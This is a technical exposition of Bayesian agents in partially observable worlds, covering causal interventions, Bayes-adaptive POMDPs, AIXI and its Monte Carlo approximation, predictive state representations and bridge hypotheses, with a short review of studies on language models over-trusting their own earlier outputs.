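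In the same way, an agent learns from the effects of its actions, not from having chosen them. In *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (2009), Ortega and Braun derive a policy from this. They suppose a designer has one expert for each possible environment and wants a single agent that behaves, on average, as much like the right expert as possible. If the agent only watches, the best solution is the usual Bayesian mixture. If it acts, the best solution weights each expert by its prior and the probabilities it gave to the observations, but not by those it gave to the actions. The agent can then pick an expert at random according to these weights and do what that expert would do, a method called Thompson sampling.

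Ordinary control theory already treats actions as interventions rather than evidence. In a POMDP, the functions T(s, a, s′) and O(s′, a, o) take the action as an input and assign it no probability. Ortega and colleagues describe such actions as indexes, each of which picks one probability distribution out of a family. An engineer who "conditions on the action" is therefore choosing a distribution, and gets the interventional posterior without having to think about causation. This is also why the belief state in the tiger problem did not depend on the agent's policy. A cautious agent and a reckless one would have the same beliefs if both listened twice and heard the same two sounds. Self-delusion becomes a danger when someone learns a single model from recordings and treats both actions and observations as data.

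### When an action is evidence

The cancellation holds only if everything about the world that influenced the agent's choice is in the history the agent is now using.

This condition usually fails for someone else's action. Suppose the doctor in the earlier example considers a bacterium and a virus equally likely. A test is positive in 90% of bacterial cases and 20% of viral ones, and the doctor prescribes an antibiotic whenever it is positive. A colleague who sees only the prescription should raise the probability of a bacterium from 50% to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.2) = 82%. The prescription is a percept for the colleague, so P(a | θ) belongs in the calculation. The same is true for anyone who watches the expert reach for a box.

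The doctor has read the test result and is already 82% sure before writing the prescription, so writing it gives the doctor no further evidence. A doctor who counted the prescription as a second positive test would get 0.9² ÷ (0.9² + 0.2²) = 95% from a single test.

Now suppose that a year later the doctor finds the prescription but has forgotten the test result, and the laboratory has deleted it. The doctor is then in the colleague's position and should again say 82%. The handwriting makes no difference. With m for the lost result, the probability of the prescription given the illness is

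P(a | θ) = Σₘ P(m | θ) × π(a | m)

which is 0.9 for a bacterium and 0.2 for a virus, so it no longer cancels. The reason need not have been conscious in the first place. If the doctor prescribed on a hunch, and the hunch came from a symptom that the doctor noticed without being able to name, then the prescription carries some information about that symptom, even for the doctor.

Control theorists call the missing condition perfect recall, which means that an agent's information at each moment includes everything it knew before. *Designer's Approach*, a text on control problems without perfect recall, points out that the usual step-by-step way of evaluating a policy relies on it. The text's simplest case is a POMDP agent that acts only on its current observation. An agent that forgets resembles a team whose members can't share what they know. *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control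 via Change of Measure* (2025) studies such teams, including the one in Witsenhausen's counterexample, a famous control problem. In that problem, the first controller sees a number exactly and may shift it. The second gets only a noisy reading of the shifted number and has to cancel as much of it as possible.

The first controller's policy affects what the second controller should infer from its reading. If the policy is to shift every number to the nearest multiple of ten and the noise is small, a reading of 9 means the number is almost certainly 10. If the first controller never shifts anything, the same reading means the number is around 9. An agent with perfect recall never has to reason like this about its own earlier policy, because it remembers both what it saw and what it did.

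If the agent can observe the hidden state directly, conditioning and intervening agree. For example, if each box has a label showing what is inside, the agent knows where the prize is before it chooses, so its choice can't change that belief. The two also nearly agree when the results of actions are informative enough. If the best slot machine paid out 99% of the time and the others 1%, a single failure would be 99-to-one evidence against that machine being the best, far stronger than the six-to-one evidence the deluded agent takes from its own pull. The error does the most harm when percepts carry little information about the hidden state.

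The cancellation also assumes that nothing else in the world chooses actions the way the agent does. An agent that might be facing a copy of itself could have reason to treat its own action as evidence of the copy's action, and some proposed agents are designed to do this.

### The lesson for language models

Ortega and colleagues warned in a 2021 report about sequence models, which learn to predict the next item in a sequence and include the models behind chatbots. A language model learns from text by people who knew things they did not write down. When it generates text, its own words enter the same context as the user's, and it conditions on both in the same way. The report opens with an imagined fast-food assistant that says the menu is cheeseburgers, accepts the customer's correction that it is tacos, and says cheeseburgers again when asked a moment later.

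One proposed remedy changes how the learner is trained. The learner chooses and takes an action, then an expert who knows the hidden state reveals what the right action would have been, and training adjusts the learner towards that answer. The rest of the round follows from what the learner did. This teaches the learner to treat its past actions as interventions, but the expert has to be available throughout training. Recordings of an expert are not enough, because if the learner opens box 2 where the recorded expert opened box 1, the recording does not show what would have happened next. A recording that starts with box 2 cannot fill the gap, since it comes from a round in which the prize was somewhere else. In 2021 Ortega and colleagues called learning from recordings alone an open problem.

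Experiments from 2025 and 2026 found related errors in language models, though often weaker ones in newer or larger models. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked a small Google model about the latitudes of cities and then asked again. It changed its answer 32.5% of the time when it couldn't see its first answer and 13.1% when it could, although the first answer contained no new information about the city. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) showed models invented opinions on moral dilemmas. GPT-4o favoured the opinion it was shown 91% of the time when it was told the opinion was its own earlier answer and 17% when it was told the opinion came from another AI, but for the newer GPT-5.4 the gap was only five percentage points. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun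 and colleagues (2025) found that inserting mistakes into a model's record of a simple adding task made it more likely to make new ones. Larger models had the same problem, but the models they tested that reason before answering did not. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave models records of slot-machine play in which one action kept recurring. A model with 2 billion parameters repeated that action 96% of the time regardless of the reward, and one with 27 billion did so 14% of the time. A tendency to continue patterns in the text could produce most of these results, so they don't establish that the models mistake their own actions for evidence as the deluded agent does.

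## When the rules of the world are unknown too

Alice could track Everett's switch because she knew he reports its position correctly nine times in ten. If she doesn't know how accurate he is, she can treat his accuracy as one more hidden fact and track it along with the switch. Ross, Chaib-draa and Pineau (2007), in *Bayes-Adaptive POMDPs*, turned this idea into a general model, in which an agent learns the rules by updating its belief state.

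### Counts as part of the hidden state

Learning the odds is easy when the agent can see the state. If Alice could check the switch after every report, she would estimate Everett's accuracy as the share of reports that were right. To have an estimate before the first report, she would start with some imaginary ones. Three right and one wrong would give an estimate of 75%. So would 300 right and 100 wrong, but it would then take far more real reports to change her estimate.

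This method uses the Dirichlet distribution, which covers every possible set of odds and needs only one count per outcome. Bayes' rule then amounts to adding one to the count of whatever happened, and the predicted probability of an outcome is its count divided by the total. An agent that knows none of the odds in a POMDP needs a count for every way an action can lead from one state to another, and for every observation that can follow an action in each state. *Learning in POMDPs with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Katt, Oliehoek and Amato, 2018) gives a formula for the number of counts, which comes to 24 for the tiger problem, with its two states, three actions and two sounds.

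When the switch is out of sight, Alice doesn't know which count to raise. Suppose she thinks it equally likely to be up or down and starts with counts of 3 right reports and 1 wrong. She sends a 0, which leaves the switch alone, and Everett reports that it is up. Either it is up and he was right (75%), which makes the counts 4 and 1, or it is down and he was wrong (25%), which makes them 3 and 2. She has to keep both possibilities. The table shows what happens when she sends another 0.

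| Everett's reports | If the switch is up | If the switch is down | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50%, with 3 right and 1 wrong | 50%, with 3 right and 1 wrong | 75% |
| Up | 75%, with 4 right and 1 wrong | 25%, with 3 right and 2 wrong | 75% |
| Up, then up | 86%, with 5 right and 1 wrong | 14%, with 3 right and 3 wrong | 79% |
| Up, then down | 50%, with 4 right and 2 wrong | 50%, with 4 right and 2 wrong | 67% |

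For the third row, the probability that the switch is up and Everett is right again is 0.75 × 4/5 = 0.6. The probability that it is down and he is wrong again is 0.25 × 2/5 = 0.1. Dividing each by their sum gives 86% and 14%.

The last row is more surprising. Alice left the switch alone, so one of the two conflicting reports was wrong. She can't tell which, so she is back to 50% on the switch, but she has learned that Everett is less reliable than she thought.

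In the Bayes-adaptive model, the hidden state pairs the world's state with the counts, and the belief state is a distribution over such pairs. The agent knows exactly how a pair changes. The world's state changes with the probabilities that the counts imply, and then the matching count goes up by one. So an agent that doesn't know the rules of its world faces an ordinary POMDP with known rules and a larger hidden state. It can use the same predict-and-correct update as before, and it can decide whether an experiment is worth doing in the same way that the agent in the tiger problem decided whether to listen. Ross, Pineau and colleagues (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach for Learning and Planning*, point out that a single plan can then balance learning the rules, finding out the present state and collecting rewards.

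The larger hidden state makes computation much harder. Alice had to track only two possibilities because she knew how her actions moved the switch. If the switch sometimes stuck, each possible sequence of positions would imply its own counts, and after 20 rounds she would have more than a million sequences to weigh. The counts can also grow without limit, so the model has infinitely many states. Ross and colleagues call the exact method intractable for practical purposes. Katt and colleagues approximate it by keeping a sample of state-and-count pairs and simulating possible futures from them, which let them solve problems that earlier methods could not handle.

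Katt and colleagues also warn that the agent may never learn the odds. The true counts would approach the right proportions, but the agent doesn't see them, and its belief about them may not settle. If Alice had started with one right report and one wrong, then "the switch is up and Everett is usually right" and "the switch is down and Everett is usually wrong" would predict the same reports whatever she sent, so they would always stay equally likely. As Ross and colleagues note, either would do for predicting what she will observe.

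### From unknown odds to unknown worlds

A Bayes-adaptive agent still needs a complete list of the world's states, and it assumes that the odds never change. Alice could not use the method if she had no idea that Everett had a switch.

A more general agent can take whole environments as its hypotheses. It starts with a prior weight w(ν) for each environment ν, and after a history h with actions a and percepts e, Bayes' rule gives

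w(ν | h) = w(ν) × ν(e||a) ÷ ξ(e||a)

where

ξ(e||a) = Σ_ν w(ν) × ν(e||a)

As before, the double bar means that the actions are given as inputs, not predicted. The sum ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the mixture. It predicts the next percept by averaging the predictions of all the environments, weighted by each environment's posterior probability.

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) proves that a mixture of environments is itself an environment, so the agent can plan in the mixture as if it were a single world with known rules. The plan automatically takes future learning into account, because each imagined percept changes the mixture's weights, which determine the next prediction.

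A POMDP is one such environment. To find the probability of the next percept, we run the belief-state update over the history and average over the hidden states. This calculation is internal to each hypothesis. The agent can compare a hypothesis with four hidden states to one with a million without a common list of states, because both assign probabilities to the same percepts.

The history therefore takes the place of the state in the general theory. It contains all the information the agent has, so the summary each hypothesis requires can be computed from it, such as four probabilities for the corridor or a count of sounds for the tiger. But the history grows with every cycle and never repeats, so the agent can't return to the same history to see whether another action turns out better. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) names the loss of the Markov property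 as one reason guarantees of good performance are hard to prove in this setting.

### AIXI

This leaves the choice of environments and of their weights. Hutter's answer to both defines AIXI, whose name combines "AI" with the letter xi.

AIXI considers every environment that is lower semicomputable, meaning that some program can produce rising estimates that approach each of the environment's probabilities, though it may never indicate how close they are. The class includes every computable environment, for which a program can calculate the probabilities to any desired accuracy, and therefore the corridor, the tiger problem and every other POMDP with computable probabilities. It also includes some defective environments, whose probabilities add up to less than one because the program behind them may run forever without producing the next percept. Hutter can't leave these out because, although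 a program can list the whole class, no program can list only the environments whose probabilities add up to one.

The weight of an environment ν is 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it on a fixed universal Turing machine (a machine that can run any program). Each additional bit halves the weight, so an environment that needs ten more bits than another starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight. Ray Solomonoff introduced this kind of prior in 1964 for predicting sequences, and Hutter extended it to agents that act. The prior keeps every hypothesis that fits the evidence but favours the simple ones.

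The lengths depend on which universal machine one picks. Hutter considers this minor, since one machine can imitate another with a translation program of fixed length, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that a badly chosen prior can prevent AIXI from ever acting well.

In cycle t of a life that lasts m cycles, AIXI chooses the action

aₜ = argmax_{aₜ} Σ_{eₜ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{eₘ} [rₜ + … + rₘ] × Σ_ν 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(e₁…eₘ || a₁…aₘ)

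The formula is easiest to read from right to left.

- The last sum is the mixture. It gives the probability of the agent's actual past followed by one imagined future.
- The square brackets contain the total reward in that future.
- Each Σ over a percept averages over what the environment might return, and each max picks the best action at that point. They alternate because the agent will choose each later action after seeing the percepts before it.
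- The argmax at the front picks the action with the highest expected total.

The formula includes the posterior weights only implicitly, because an environment that gave the actual past a low probability contributes little to the last sum. Dividing everything by the overall probability of the past would turn the terms into proper posteriors, but it would scale every action's total equally, so the chosen action would not change.

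*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) gives an equivalent version that uses only deterministic programs, each weighted by 2 to the power of minus its length. AIXI learns by dropping every program whose output conflicts with the history. This version also covers noisy environments, because a noisy environment is a mixture of deterministic ones. A fair coin, for example, is a mixture of programs that each contain a different series of flips.

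### Alice with a preference for simplicity

Alice originally gave each of Everett's four possible rules a probability of 25%. Suppose instead that the shortest programs for the rules have lengths of 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits. (These lengths are made up, and a real machine would need longer programs.)

| Everett's rule | Code length | Starting weight | After Alice sends 1 and gets 1 | After Alice sends 1 and gets 0 |
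|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 4/5 |
| Always 1 | 2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Copy | 3 | 1/8 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Invert | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 1/5 |

The evidence eliminates the same rules as before, but the remaining rules are no longer equally probable. "Always 1" is one bit shorter than "copy", so it is twice as probable. If Alice keeps sending 1s, the evidence can't distinguish the two rules, and the ratio stays at the two to one set by the prior.

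This can change what she does. In the version of the game where sending a 1 loses a quarter of a point, Alice needed more than two further rounds to justify trying a 0. Now a 0 earns 2/3 of a point on average and a 1 earns 3/4, so trying a 0 loses only 1/12 of a point. The trial has a two-thirds chance of showing her that she can save a quarter of a point in every later round. That is an average gain of 1/6 of a point per round, so one further round is enough to justify the trial.

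### What AIXI is certain to learn

AIXI's main guarantee concerns its predictions. Let μ be the true environment, and let "past" stand for the history before cycle k. Veness and colleagues give a full proof of a theorem of Hutter's, which in AIXI's case says that

Σₖ E[ Σ_{eₖ} ( μ(eₖ | past, aₖ) − ξ(eₖ | past, aₖ) )² ] ≤ K(μ) × ln 2

The squared error in each cycle is the sum, over all possible percepts, of the squared difference between the percept's true probability and the mixture's probability for it. E is the average over the percepts that μ might produce. By the theorem, the average squared error, added up over all cycles, is at most about 0.69 times the length in bits of the shortest program for the true environment. If that program has 1,000 bits, the total is at most 693, so the average squared error can exceed 0.01 in no more than 69,300 cycles, even if the agent runs forever.

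The proof uses the fact that the true environment μ is one of the terms in the mixture, so the mixture gives any series of percepts at least 2^(−K(μ)) times the probability that μ gives it. For a 1,000-bit environment, the true probability of the history is at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times the mixture's. The ratio of the two probabilities is a product of one factor per cycle, so its logarithm is a sum of one term per cycle. On average, each term is at least as large as that cycle's squared error. The sum can't exceed K(μ) × ln 2, so the total squared error can't either, on average. The actions appear in the proof only as conditions (Hutter calls them "pure spectators"), so the result holds for any series of actions.

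The theorem assumes that the true environment is computable and so is in the mixture, an assumption called realizability. It does not assume that the environment has few states, that its rules stay the same, or that the agent can recover from its mistakes. Veness and colleagues also prove a version for a mixture that lacks the true environment but contains a good approximation to it. The bound then has an extra term for how much worse the approximation predicts than the true environment does. If this term grows more slowly than the number of cycles, the average error per cycle still shrinks to zero.

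The bound limits the total error but not when it occurs. An environment might follow a simple rule for a million cycles and then switch to another, and the mixture may well give the switch a low probability until it happens. The bound is also loose for complicated worlds. If the shortest program for the true environment is a billion bits long, the theorem allows more error than most agents could make in a lifetime.

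A more important limit is that the theorem covers only the actions the agent takes. Suppose that Everett's true rule is "copy". Its code length in the example is 3 bits, so the total error can't exceed 3 × ln 2 = 2.08. When Alice sends her first 1, the mixture gives the reply 1 a probability of only 3/8, and the squared errors for the two possible replies add up to 0.78. After that, she sends only 1s and correctly expects 1s in reply, so her total stays at 0.78, but she still gives a probability of two thirds to the wrong rule. If she sent a 0, the squared errors would add another 0.89, for a total of 1.67. That is still within the bound, so the theorem holds whether or not she ever sends a 0 and learns from the error.

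This is on-policy convergence, meaning that the mixture's predictions become accurate along the histories that the agent's own policy produces. The theorem does not cover off-policy predictions, which are about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. The agent needs those predictions to tell whether it is acting well. In one of Hutter's examples, the agent's first action determines whether its reward is 1 in every cycle or 0 in every cycle, and the agent cannot know in advance which action leads to which reward. An agent that picks the wrong action will still predict its rewards perfectly from then on. Hutter concludes that no useful bound on lost reward can depend on K(μ) alone.

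### Why no computer can run AIXI

Calculating K(ν) requires finding the shortest program for ν, and so ruling out every shorter program, including those that have run for a long time without finishing. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether a program will ever finish. The mixture is hard to calculate for the same reason, because a program that has produced nothing for a billion steps may still produce a percept.

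An algorithm can improve its estimate of the mixture by running more programs for longer, but it can't tell how far off it still is. Hutter calls AIXI "limit-computable" for this reason, and describes it as a definition more than an algorithm. (It also means that AIXI is not one of the computable environments it considers, which causes trouble when the world contains AIXI itself.)

Planning would take a lot of computation even if the mixture took none. With two actions and two percepts, each cycle has four possible action-percept pairs, so looking 20 cycles ahead means going through about a trillion futures.

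Hutter's first attempt at a computable version, AIXItl, considers only programs of up to l bits and allows each t steps per cycle. He proved that, by a measure of his own, it is at least as good as any other agent within the same limits. But it needs about t × 2^l steps per cycle, and 2^l is more than 10³⁰ when l is only 100.

### The Monte Carlo approximation

Between 2009 and 2011, Veness, Hutter and colleagues developed the first approximation of AIXI that could run on an ordinary workstation. They replaced the two parts of AIXI that are impossible to carry out, the mixture over all programs and the search through all futures.

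For the mixture, their agent writes its history as a string of bits and predicts each new bit from the most recent ones. The number of bits it needs can depend on their values. After a 1, the last bit might be enough, while after a 0 it might need the last five. Such a rule can be drawn as a tree. For each context (a string of recent bits) in the tree, the agent counts how often a 0 and a 1 followed. Context tree weighting, a data compression technique, then averages the predictions of all trees up to a maximum depth, giving more weight to small trees. The time this takes grows only in proportion to the depth.

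The agent has no hidden states, and its contexts consist of bits it has seen, so it always knows which count to raise and avoids the Bayes-adaptive agent's difficulty. But it ignores everything older than the maximum depth. In the tiger problem, the depth was 96 bits and each cycle took up 11, so the agent based its predictions on fewer than nine cycles.

To plan, the agent samples possible futures from its model, most of them for the actions that look best so far. This is Monte Carlo tree search, which had recently done well in computer Go. The agent looked between 2 and 12 cycles ahead, depending on the task.

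Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine tasks without telling it the rules. For the eight smaller tasks, the table shows the average reward per cycle over 5,000 test cycles and the amount of practice and search the agent used. Veness and colleagues describe its performance with these resources as optimal or nearly so.

| Task | Reward per cycle | Cycles of practice | Search time per cycle |
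|---|---|---|---|
| Four-cell corridor in which every view is the same | 0.50 | 5,000 | 0.1 s |
| Maze with cheese, seeing only the adjacent walls | 1.28 | 2,500 | 0.5 s |
| Tiger problem | 1.12 | 25,000 | 10.6 s |
| Tiger problem in which the agent must listen sitting down and stand up to open a door | 3.97 | 50,000 | 12.6 s |
| 4 × 4 grid in which every view is the same | 0.24 | 25,000 | 0.3 s |
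| Noughts and crosses against a random player | 0.60 | 500,000 | 4.1 s |
| Rock-paper-scissors against a player who repeats rock after winning with it | 0.25 | 10,000 | 2.5 s |
| Kuhn poker, a game with three cards | 0.06 | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s |

In the tiger problem, an agent that knows the rules can wait for a lead of two sounds from the start and earn about 1.08 points per move. The learning agent, which started without them, needed 25,000 cycles of practice to do equally well, allowing for luck. In Kuhn poker, the best possible average against this opponent is 1/18, or about 0.056 per round, and the agent needed five million cycles to reach it.

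The tasks tested learning more than planning. When Veness and colleagues replaced the tree search with a simpler method that tries each action once and then simulates random moves, the score in the extended tiger problem fell from 3.97 to −0.97. On the other seven tasks the difference was small or zero, which they attributed to their "modest set of test domains".

The ninth task was a version of the arcade game Pacman with about 10⁶⁰ states. The agent saw only the walls around it, any food or ghosts in a direct line, whether food was nearby and whether a power pill was in effect. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts. It did not learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, which makes them harmless, and it sometimes moved erratically in long empty corridors. Nobody knows the best possible score, so it is hard to judge how good the agent was.

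These experiments don't test how AIXI would explore. Veness and colleagues' agent looks only a few cycles ahead, so unlike AIXI, it would often miss the later benefits of trying something unfamiliar. They therefore made it act at random at least 90% of the time at first and gradually less often. Their proof that the agent's average reward approaches the best possible applies only to environments where the rules are fixed, only a fixed number of recent cycles matter, and no mistake is permanent.

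### What came of it

In 2012 Hutter called the Monte Carlo agent a practical breakthrough that had silenced the complaint that his approach was only a theory. He thought a variant could feasibly learn hundreds of arcade games by trial and error. The approach has not scaled as he hoped. In 2026, Kim and Lee tested a computable version of their own universal agent, AIQI, on rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid, all from the 2010 set.

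AIXI models the environment and simulates futures, whereas AIQI uses the same kind of Bayesian mixture to predict how much reward will follow if it takes a given action now and then carries on as usual. It then takes the action with the highest predicted reward, except for a small fraction of random moves. Kim and Lee prove that, with suitable settings, AIQI eventually comes as close to optimal as one likes if its hypothesis class contains the correct predictor. An agent can therefore do well in an unknown world without working out the world's rules.

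Other researchers have tried to make the mixture computable. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, from 2002, favours environments that are quick to compute as well as simple, but Genewein and colleagues consider such versions still impractical. They see more promise in training a large neural network to predict sequences from many different sources. The lower the probability the network gave to what came next, the more training penalizes it. The Bayesian mixture over the sources has the lowest possible average penalty, so a network that does well must behave like that mixture, even though nobody has written out the hypotheses or their weights. On this view, training language models on internet text roughly approximates Solomonoff's ideal predictor, and a system that added planning would resemble AIXI. Genewein and colleagues call these arguments neither complete nor conclusive. A network that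 learns only from recordings is also open to the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues described.

Hutter, who founded the theory of AIXI, is a co-author of the 2026 report by Genewein and colleagues. The report describes AIXI as the best-understood formal limit of machine intelligence, but says that practical algorithms that scale remain "elusive" and that the theory is not the main driver of modern AI. It compares the theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't immediately provide a recipe for building a combustion engine. It also says engineers might build a superintelligent system before anyone closes the gap between the theory and deep learning.

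## Which hidden states can interaction tell apart?

Even an agent that considers every computable environment can't learn a fact that makes no difference to its percepts. Suppose Everett has a second switch under the table, and his replies do not depend on it. Alice is 70% sure it is up. Whatever she sends, each reply is equally probable whether the switch is up or down, so after a million rounds she is still 70% sure.

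Two hidden states are observationally equivalent if they give every series of percepts the same probability under every series of actions. The definition also applies to whole environments. By Bayes' rule, after a history h with actions a and percepts e, the weights of two environments stand in the ratio

w(ν₁ | h) ÷ w(ν₂ | h) = [w(ν₁) ÷ w(ν₂)] × [ν₁(e||a) ÷ ν₂(e||a)]

If the environments are equivalent, the last bracket is always 1, so the ratio stays at its prior value. Both weights may grow as other hypotheses lose weight, but they grow by the same factor.

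When Alice kept sending 1s, she could have told "always 1" from "copy" by sending a 0, but no bit she can send will tell her the position of the second switch. Whether two states are equivalent depends on what the agent can do, though. If Alice could look under the table, she would have a new action and a new percept, and the two positions of the switch would no longer be equivalent.

### States that a test tells apart

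Calude, Calude and Khoussainov (1996), in *Deterministic Automata*, show how to simplify a machine without randomness by merging all its equivalent states. Two states are equivalent if every series of inputs produces the same outputs from both, so an observer can never tell them apart. The merged machine behaves exactly like the original and has as few states as possible. Any other machine of that size with the same behaviour differs from it only in the names of its states.

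States that look alike need not be equivalent. Cells 2 and 4 of the corridor give the same blank view, but a move east reaches the goal 90% of the time from cell 2 and 10% of the time from cell 4. An agent can tell them apart by moving, but the move also changes its position.

Edward Moore, the first to study such experiments, proved in 1956 that this can make it impossible for any experiment to determine which state a machine started in, even if any two of its states are distinguishable (*Inexhaustible uncertainty*). This can happen in a machine with only four states. In the example below, the agent knows the table and sees only the number that the machine displays.

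| State | Display | State after pressing 0 | State after pressing 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Suppose the machine starts in state 1. The display reads 0, which rules out only state 4. If the agent presses 0, the machine goes to state 4, as it would have from state 3. If the agent presses 1, the machine goes to state 3, as it would have from state 2. Either way, one other starting state remains possible after the first press, and no later press can rule it out, because the machine is now in the same state whichever of the two it started in. With a second copy of the machine in the same starting state, the agent could press 0 on one and 1 on the other, but an agent usually has only one copy of its world.

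The loss does not harm the agent's predictions. In this machine, the first press always reveals the current state, even when it erases the evidence about the starting state. Once two starting states have merged, they can no longer lead to different percepts, so an agent that wants only to predict or control the future can forget which one it started in. Similarly, a doctor who gives an antibiotic before taking a blood sample may never learn which bacterium caused the fever, but the patient still recovers. If the patient has infected someone else, the bacterium's identity still matters, and the doctor can test the second patient for it.

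### Predictions in place of hidden states

An agent can tell hidden states apart only by differences in what it observes, so it could drop hidden states and track what it expects to observe instead. Littman, Sutton and Singh developed this idea in *Predictive Representations of State* (2001) for environments with both actions and randomness. A test is a series of actions paired with observations, such as "float and see 0, then reset and see 1". Its prediction is the probability of those observations, given the history so far, if the agent takes those actions. A predictive state representation, or PSR, is a set of tests whose predictions are enough to calculate the prediction for every other test. The agent stores those predictions in place of the belief state that a POMDP agent would store.

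To update the prediction for a test t after taking action a and observing o, the agent calculates

P(t | h, a, o) = P(a, o, then t | h) ÷ P(a, o | h)

Both terms on the right are predictions for tests that start from the old history, so the agent can work them out from the numbers it already has.

Littman and colleagues' example is a machine that occupies one of five cells in a row. The "float" action moves it one cell left or right at random, or leaves it in place if it would move past the end. The "reset" action sends it to cell 5. The agent observes a 1 if it resets when the machine is already in cell 5, and a 0 otherwise. The table shows both kinds of agent from a reset onward.

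| Floats since the reset | Belief state (cells 1 to 5) | Reset and see 1 | Float and see 0, then reset and see 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0, 0.125, 0.125, 0.375, 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.063, 0.063, 0.25, 0.25, 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.313 |

Each row has a different pair of predictions on the right, so the pair identifies the row and everything that follows from it. An agent that remembered only its last ten actions could not do this, because it would confuse ten floats with twelve.

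In this example, the rule for computing the next pair from the current one is complicated. Littman and colleagues mostly study a simpler kind of PSR, in which the prediction for every test is a weighted sum of the predictions for the chosen tests. This kind needs five tests here, and they prove that it never needs more tests than there are states in the smallest POMDP for the same environment.

(No two of the five cells are equivalent, yet the agent can't reliably find out which cell the machine is in. Floating always shows a 0, and the first reset puts the machine in cell 5, so the agent gets at most one informative observation before the evidence is gone.)

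An agent with a PSR makes only claims that it could check with a test, and it never has to choose between equivalent descriptions. A Bayes-adaptive Alice could not decide between "the switch is up and Everett is usually right" and "the switch is down and Everett is usually wrong". Both descriptions give the same prediction for every test, so they are one state in a PSR. In 2001, Littman and colleagues hoped that this would make environments easier to learn, but they left it to later work to show that it did.

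The agent loses track of facts that do not affect its observations. *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations* (Baisero and Amato, 2021) describes an agent that walks up and down a corridor of five cells. It earns a reward for picking up a load at one end when it has none, and another for dropping the load at the other end. It observes whether it is at the loading end, at the unloading end or in between, but not the load or the reward. There are ten states, since the agent can be in any of the five cells with or without a load. Five tests are enough to predict every observation, because the load has no effect on what the agent sees.

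A POMDP agent can still infer whether it is loaded from the rules and its recent visit to the loading end. An agent that keeps only the five predictions can't, and Baisero and Amato prove that no function of a PSR's predictions is guaranteed to recover the rewards. The closest approximation for the corridor gives half the reward at each end, whether or not the agent is loaded. An agent that maximized this approximation would stand still at one end forever, collecting half-rewards that the real task doesn't give. Baisero and Amato also found that a good number of the POMDPs in a standard collection have rewards that an ordinary linear PSR can't represent exactly. They fix this by predicting rewards as well as observations, which recovers the part of the hidden state that matters to the task.

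### What AIXI believes about the world

Like a PSR, AIXI does not represent differences that cannot be observed. Its hypotheses consist only of percept probabilities, so two observationally equivalent worlds are the same hypothesis.

Suppose AIXI has played the tiger problem for a long time and has just heard two sounds from the left. It predicts the next sound and the reward for each door as accurately as an agent that knows the rules. But one program that makes these predictions tracks the tiger's position, while another counts how many more sounds have come from the left than from the right. Both programs compute the same function, and the function's weight depends only on the length of the shortest program that computes it. So AIXI assigns a probability to getting the tiger's penalty if it opens the left door, but no separate probability to the tiger being there.

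The version of AIXI that weighs individual programs counts equivalent ones separately. If a program with a useless second switch is 20 bits longer than one without it, it starts with about a millionth of the shorter program's weight. No evidence changes that ratio and no prediction depends on it, although it resembles an opinion about the switch. A "world state" in AIXI is at most a pattern on some program's work tape, and nothing identifies which pattern it is.

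### Cai and the coloured tiles

A program that predicts percepts by simulating a world must also translate some part of that world into percepts. In *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, Bensinger (2013) calls an uncertain belief about this translation a bridge hypothesis, and illustrates it with an imaginary agent named Cai.

Cai believes that it is the middle tile of a three-by-three grid. It sees four colours at a time, which it takes to be those of the tiles to its south, west, north and east. Every tile is white, black or grey, and its next colour depends on its neighbours' current colours. Cai considers two explanations.

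Hypothesis A has a simple bridge, in which Cai sees black as cyan, white as yellow and grey as magenta. Its physics is more complicated. Neighbouring grey and white tiles exchange shades, but a white tile between a white tile and a grey one turns black. A black tile between two white ones turns white, unless it touches a third white tile.

Hypothesis B has simple physics. Neighbouring grey and white tiles exchange shades, and nothing else changes. The bridge is more complicated, because Cai sees a grey tile to its north as cyan.

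The next table applies both sets of rules to what Cai has seen. The bottom row and Cai itself are always black, and tiles the table does not mention are white.

| Step | Colours to the south, west, north and east | Tiles under A | Tiles under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cyan, yellow, yellow, magenta | East grey | East grey |
| 2 | Cyan, yellow, yellow, yellow | Upper right grey | Upper right grey |
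| 3 | Cyan, yellow, cyan, magenta | North black, east grey | North and east grey |
| 4 | Cyan, yellow, yellow, yellow | Upper right grey | Upper left and upper right grey |
| 5, if A is true | Cyan, yellow, cyan, magenta | North black, east grey | |
| 5, if B is true | Cyan, magenta, cyan, magenta | | West, north and east grey |

After four steps, both hypotheses fit everything Cai has seen, although they disagree about which tiles are grey. The next step will separate them, since A predicts yellow to the west and B predicts magenta. Other hypotheses can never be told apart this way. For example, if we swap "black" and "white" throughout Hypothesis A, in both the physics and the bridge, the new hypothesis will always predict the same colours as A.

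Bensinger argues that an agent has to weigh the simplicity of its description of the world against the simplicity of the bridges from that world to its experience. If bridges can be arbitrarily complicated, an agent could believe that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate bridge from each atom to some complex experience. If bridges have to be extremely simple, it will conclude that the world consists of objects shaped like its own perceptions.

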